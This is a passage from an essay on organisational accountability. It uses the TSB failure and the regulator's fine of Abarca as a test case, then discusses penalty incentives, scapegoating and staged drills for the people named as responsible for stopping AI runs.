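TSB is a fair test of this reply. Abarca was senior enough to demand better evidence from SABIS, and the regulator penalised him for not getting it, so he doesn't seem to have been blamed for something he couldn't control. But SABIS belonged to TSB's own parent company, which probably made it harder to challenge. Other executives and the board also had a part in the decision to go ahead, yet he was the only executive the regulators fined over the failure. Matching responsibility with power can make one person's penalty fair, but it doesn't ensure that everyone else who deserved a penalty receives one. The much larger fine on the bank partly makes up for that.

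Defensive behaviour is easier to steer than to eliminate. Someone who would lose their job over a missed incident but faces no penalty for an unnecessary pause will pause too often, which may be tolerable for internal evaluations. If the same person's bonus depends on the release date, they may pause too rarely. The company chooses between these errors when it decides what to penalise, and it should set the penalties separately for each decision. An owner who stops a run too readily loses the company some time, whereas one who hesitates to warn another organization could leave its systems exposed for a month.

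People can still become scapegoats if the chart leaves their names off, because blame can fall on whoever was nearest the harm, as it did on Uber's safety driver and the employee at Meta. If the company agrees on the names in advance, it at least commits to who is responsible before it knows whom it would like to protect.

A company can check whether a named person has the power their role requires by sending them a staged alert at two in the morning. If they can't open the logs or stop the run, the company learns this before a real incident. Anyone who accepts a role should also be able to attach a reservation, such as "I can stop evaluations, but I can't see the research team's runs." If an executive doesn't respond to that reservation and one of those runs causes harm, the executive has to explain why they didn't respond.
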